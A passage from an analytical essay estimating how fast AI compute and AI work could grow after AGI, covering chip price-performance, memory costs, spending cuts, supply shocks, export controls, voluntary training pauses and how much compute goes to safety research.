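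Experts disagree about how much longer the trend can last. Genewein and colleagues consider hardware perhaps the least uncertain of their three sources of growth, since compute per dollar has risen about 1.5-fold a year for six decades. But they warn that slow memory and slow connections between chips could increasingly limit the gains unless someone develops new kinds of memory or connections.

Some past gains are also hard to repeat because they came from adding new kinds of circuits, which designers can improve but can't introduce a second time. In 2016 Nvidia added hardware for 16-bit arithmetic to its data-centre chips, and in 2017 it added tensor cores, which are circuits specialised for the matrix multiplication AI relies on. Together these raised 16-bit speed about tenfold, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues.

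The 16-bit speed of Nvidia's best chips grew 68.7 percent a year from 2007 to 2025, while their launch prices grew 22.7 percent, so speed per dollar grew about 37 percent a year and doubled every 26 months. By a rough calculation, removing a single tenfold gain, spread over the 18 years, reduces this to 21 percent a year, or a doubling every 44 months. The actual loss without the invention would have been smaller, because Nvidia would have used the space on the chip for something else. But if no comparable invention turns up after AGI, growth could easily slow to around this rate.

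| Source of improvement | Can it continue? |
|---|---|
| Smaller transistors | It has for decades, but each step is harder and atoms set a limit |
| Specialised circuits for AI | The first switch gives most of the gain, and later refinements add less |
| Shorter number formats | Only a few more halvings are possible |
| Less space for 64-bit arithmetic, which AI rarely needs | Only until there is little left to remove |
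| Several pieces of silicon in one package | Yes, but each piece costs money |
| More electricity per chip | Yes, but power and cooling cost more |

Packaging improves speed per chip more than speed per dollar, and the floor depends on speed per dollar. The machines that print chips can only expose a limited area at once, and Nvidia's largest chips had come close to that limit. Since 2024, Nvidia has joined separate pieces of silicon, called dies, into one product. Smaller dies have fewer defects, which saves some money, but two dies still need about twice as much silicon as one.

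Memory is a greater threat to the trend. For Nvidia's best chips, memory per dollar grew only 5.8 percent a year and bandwidth per dollar 5.6 percent, even slower than for its data-centre chips as a whole. At those rates, a fixed budget buys about 15 percent more of each after 30 months.

An electricity shortage would hold back developers with fixed budgets less than those trying to expand quickly. Nvidia's best chip used about 171 watts in 2007 and 1,100 watts in 2025, but its price rose much faster than its power use, so a dollar's worth of new chips uses about a tenth less power each year. A shortage could still hurt developers with fixed budgets by raising the price of electricity, which the 30-month trend leaves out.

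### Falling budgets

On the 30-month trend, a fixed budget buys 32 percent more compute each year. If spending fell by 24 percent a year, the amount of compute bought each year would stay roughly constant, because 1.32 × 0.76 is about 1.

| Change in spending each year | Change in compute bought each year | Result |
|---|---|---|
| +60% | +111% | doubles in 11 months |
| +6% | +40% | doubles in 25 months |
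| none | +32% | doubles in 30 months |
| −10% | +19% | doubles in 48 months |
| −24% | about 0% | stays level |
| −40% | −21% | halves in 36 months |

A single crash in spending can set back compute purchases as much as years of smaller cuts. If spending halves and then stays level, purchases take 30 months to recover, or five years if spending falls by three-quarters.

The total amount of compute is less sensitive to spending cuts, because chips already bought keep working. Suppose purchases of computing power have grown 2.5-fold a year, as they have recently, and no chips wear out. If spending then halved, new purchases would still add about 40 percent to the total in the next year. Spending would have to fall by about 60 percent to push growth in the total below the 30-month trend. Growth would hold up this well because of the boom before the cut. After many years of level spending, older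 chips would make up much more of the total, and halving the budget would leave growth at only 16 percent.

Investors have become nervous about AI, but the available forecasts still show spending rising. Nvidia lost about $800 billion in market value within a week in November (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Shares Tumble 13% After CEO Jensen Huang Resigns*, 2026). Its shares fell more than 29 percent between the end of October and November 20, despite strong quarterly results (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Selloff Deepens as CEO Exit Raises Questions Over AI Spending*, 2026). AI stocks fell again five days later (Bomey, *The economy is hot, but stocks are not*, 2026).

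A lower share price can make raising money harder, but it doesn't directly reduce orders for chips. In October the research firm TrendForce forecast that capital spending by nine large cloud companies would rise 106 percent to $957 billion in 2026, and another 60 percent to more than $1.5 trillion in 2027. Its previous forecast for 2027 was 50 percent growth, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. In July the bank UBS expected growth to slow to 25 percent in 2027 and 6 percent in 2028, according to Read's *Among AI crowd, some investors position for slower hyperscaler spending growth*. Even if spending grew only 6 percent, purchases of computing power would grow a little faster than the 30-month trend if chip prices followed that trend.

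Thoelcke (2026), in *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power*, found that analysts were trimming their forecasts of AI spending while companies that rent out chips reported customers lined up for years. That makes a sudden collapse in demand look unlikely for now. It is much weaker evidence about demand a decade after AGI, when annual spending might be several times higher and a disappointing year could lead to much larger cuts. AGI should make computing more profitable, giving companies a reason to keep buying, but investors can still put in more than the profits justify.

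A lower bound on growth has to hold even in a market crash, but modellers often leave crashes out. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) assumes that compute grows about 180 percent a year whatever else happens, and calls this reasonable for about two years "absent a market crash".

A supply shock can push growth below the trend even if nobody cuts a budget. If a war or blockade doubled the price of chips, a fixed budget would buy half as many, undoing 30 months of progress. Higher prices already account for some of the new spending. TrendForce expects more expensive components to raise the average price of a rack of AI servers, according to EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers' 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026).

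Governments can also cut off particular buyers, so a trend in world prices doesn't guarantee growth for everyone. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that US export rules left a 23.6-fold gap in performance between restricted chips and the best ones that affected countries could freely buy, though recent changes could narrow it to 3.54-fold. On the 30-month trend, a 23.6-fold improvement takes more than 11 years. The gap is in speed per chip, so a country could partly make up for it by buying more of the weaker chips, at a higher cost.

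### Choosing to go slower

Developers can also slow down on purpose. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the main stage of training, by at least six weeks. He gave security and alignment as the main reasons and said that no incident prompted the delay, according to the passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its own model training earlier that year after a security breach involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

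The AI Futures Project estimates that a six-week delay to one of a company's training runs would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because the company's other research continues. Lifland (2026), who reports the estimate in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks it is slightly too low. The delay matters more to competition between companies. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

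Waiting before using a new model for research has a larger effect, since it slows the cycle in which AI improves AI. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, and Amodei suggests that the law should require 60 to 90 days at first. Lifland estimates that the longer wait would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Using a takeoff model from Lifland's group, Gould and Bostock (2026) found in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. These delays are modest because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

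A short delay can push capability growth below the floor only if growth was already close to it. If capability would otherwise have doubled in 29 months, a complete halt of six weeks is enough to make the doubling take longer than 30 months. If it would have doubled in seven months, the halt has to last more than 23 months.

Longer pauses would need more cooperation. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies warned that companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of AI development. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, includes safety audits but does not limit that pace.

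Capability could fall behind compute, even if compute grew very fast, if AI companies followed a shared limit on their speed. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models this choice for three competing companies, which complete the takeoff it models in 18 months. If they followed the rule that was best for them jointly, they would take 69 months, during which compute would grow nearly 3,000-fold. However, the model assumes a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, and the companies would have less reason to wait if the risk were lower.

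Some proposals would halt capability growth, putting it below the trend. Under the AI Futures Project's Plan A, the United States and China would pause AI development in 2035 at the level of top human experts, which would meet most definitions of AGI, and restart it in 2040. Over those five years, the compute a fixed budget buys would quadruple on the 30-month trend, while the ability of the best AI stayed the same.

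Growing compute would make such a pause harder to keep. Gan considers a country that starts six months behind and secretly resumes development during a pause. At first it would need 12 months to catch up with the leader, but two years later, with compute still doubling every six months, it would need only 5.7. The leader would then have less time to respond, so both countries would have to spend more on monitoring. In Gan's main example, the agreement to pause is worth its cost for about 19 months, or about 32 if monitoring costs half as much.

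The agreement could last longer if hardware improved more slowly. If compute doubled only every 30 months and nothing else in the example changed, Gan's equations imply that the agreement could last about nine years. These numbers come from a scenario, not measurements, but the direction of the effect is plausible. If compute grew only at the floor's rate, it would be easier to agree on a pause long enough to bring capability growth below the floor.

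Amodei thinks a full pause is neither feasible nor desirable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that democracies must not let authoritarian states build AI first and that AI will bring great benefits. Genewein and colleagues also expect economic pressure and international competition to work against a slowdown, though they think a serious accident or a public backlash could cause one. Delays of weeks have already happened, so on present evidence more are likely. A pause of several years would need an agreement that nobody has yet made.

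### Cheaper copies during a pause

A pause on training could still let people run existing models. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that warns about superintelligence, has proposed an international agreement that would restrict large training runs and dangerous research but keep today's AI applications available (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues). If chips kept improving at the 30-month trend, a budget that paid for 1,000 copies of a model at the start of a five-year pause would pay for 4,000 at the end. Better software for running models could add many more, if the agreement allowed research on it.

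A pause could stop the best AI from improving while the total amount of work done by AI keeps growing. Stopping both would require limits on chips or on the use of AI, which everyone who had come to rely on AI would find much harder to accept.

wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, expects a pause to do more damage. In this view, AI progress depends on cheaper chips and rising investment, and a pause would scare off the investors and leave only Moore's law. That would resemble the floor, except that the floor also needs spending to stay level. But companies that use AI for their daily work would still pay to run it, so spending might fall much less on running models than on training new ones.

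### Where the extra compute goes

Developers can also have plenty of compute but use little of it to improve AI. They need it to serve customers, and they may want or have to use more of it for safety research. The AI Futures Project has suggested a rule that would reserve at least 70 percent of a company's compute for customers and 25 percent for safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for making AI more capable. Gan assumes 50 percent at full speed.

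Gan's model, in which the pace of progress depends on the square root of research compute, gives an idea of the effect. The right-hand column keeps the same starting pace but slows compute growth to the 30-month trend.

| Share of compute for capability research | Takeoff if compute doubles every 6 months | Takeoff if compute doubles every 30 months |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18 months | 27 months |
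| 25% | 22 months | 36 months |
| 5% | 33 months | 67 months |

Fast growth in compute makes up for much of the diverted compute and lost time, but growth at the 30-month trend makes up for much less of either. Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that if compute doubles every six months, a path that originally took half of a developer's compute would take only an eighth after a year's delay. On the 30-month trend, it would still take 38 percent, which leaves less for safety work or for catching up.

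Using compute to serve customers lets existing AI do more work, so it counts as a shortfall in growth only if capability means how good the best AI is. Using compute for simulations or safety research does not increase the work done for customers or directly make models more capable.

Larger models could reduce the number of copies even as compute grows. Suppose that every 30 months an owner moves to a new model that needs three times as much compute per copy. At each switch the budget buys twice as much compute as before, which is enough for only two-thirds as many copies. After ten years and four new models, an owner who began with 1,000 copies would have about 200. The owner would presumably switch only if the new copies were worth more, and could otherwise keep the old model and be running 16,000 copies of it by then. Keeping the old model is not an option if it no longer does the job,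 as can happen in cyber-defence.

### A conditional floor

None of these failures has to be dramatic. Growth in the amount of work that AI does can be written as

work growth = (price-performance × spending × share of compute used) / compute per job,

where each term is a yearly growth factor. Suppose that price-performance grows 20 percent a year instead of 32, spending falls 10 percent, and the share of compute that does useful work falls 5 percent. If each job needs the same compute as before, work grows by a factor of 1.2 × 0.9 × 0.95, or 1.026. At that rate it takes 27 years to double. Any one of these changes alone would look like a fairly ordinary disappointment.

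Suppose that the compute a dollar buys, including the memory to use it, keeps doubling about every 30 months. Suppose also that someone keeps spending as much after inflation on running AI, can obtain the chips and is free to use them, and has enough separate work that the AI can still do. Then the amount of work that AI does will double about every 30 months, averaged over several years. This doesn't establish how quickly the best AI will improve, which could be much slower if extra compute adds little capability.

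If these conditions hold, AGI couldn't remain as expensive as it was when it arrived. A copy that cost $1 million a year to run would cost about $62,500 after ten years, which many more organisations could afford. A ban on training new models wouldn't be enough to keep the amount of AI work at its current level. Governments would also have to limit the chips or how people use them.
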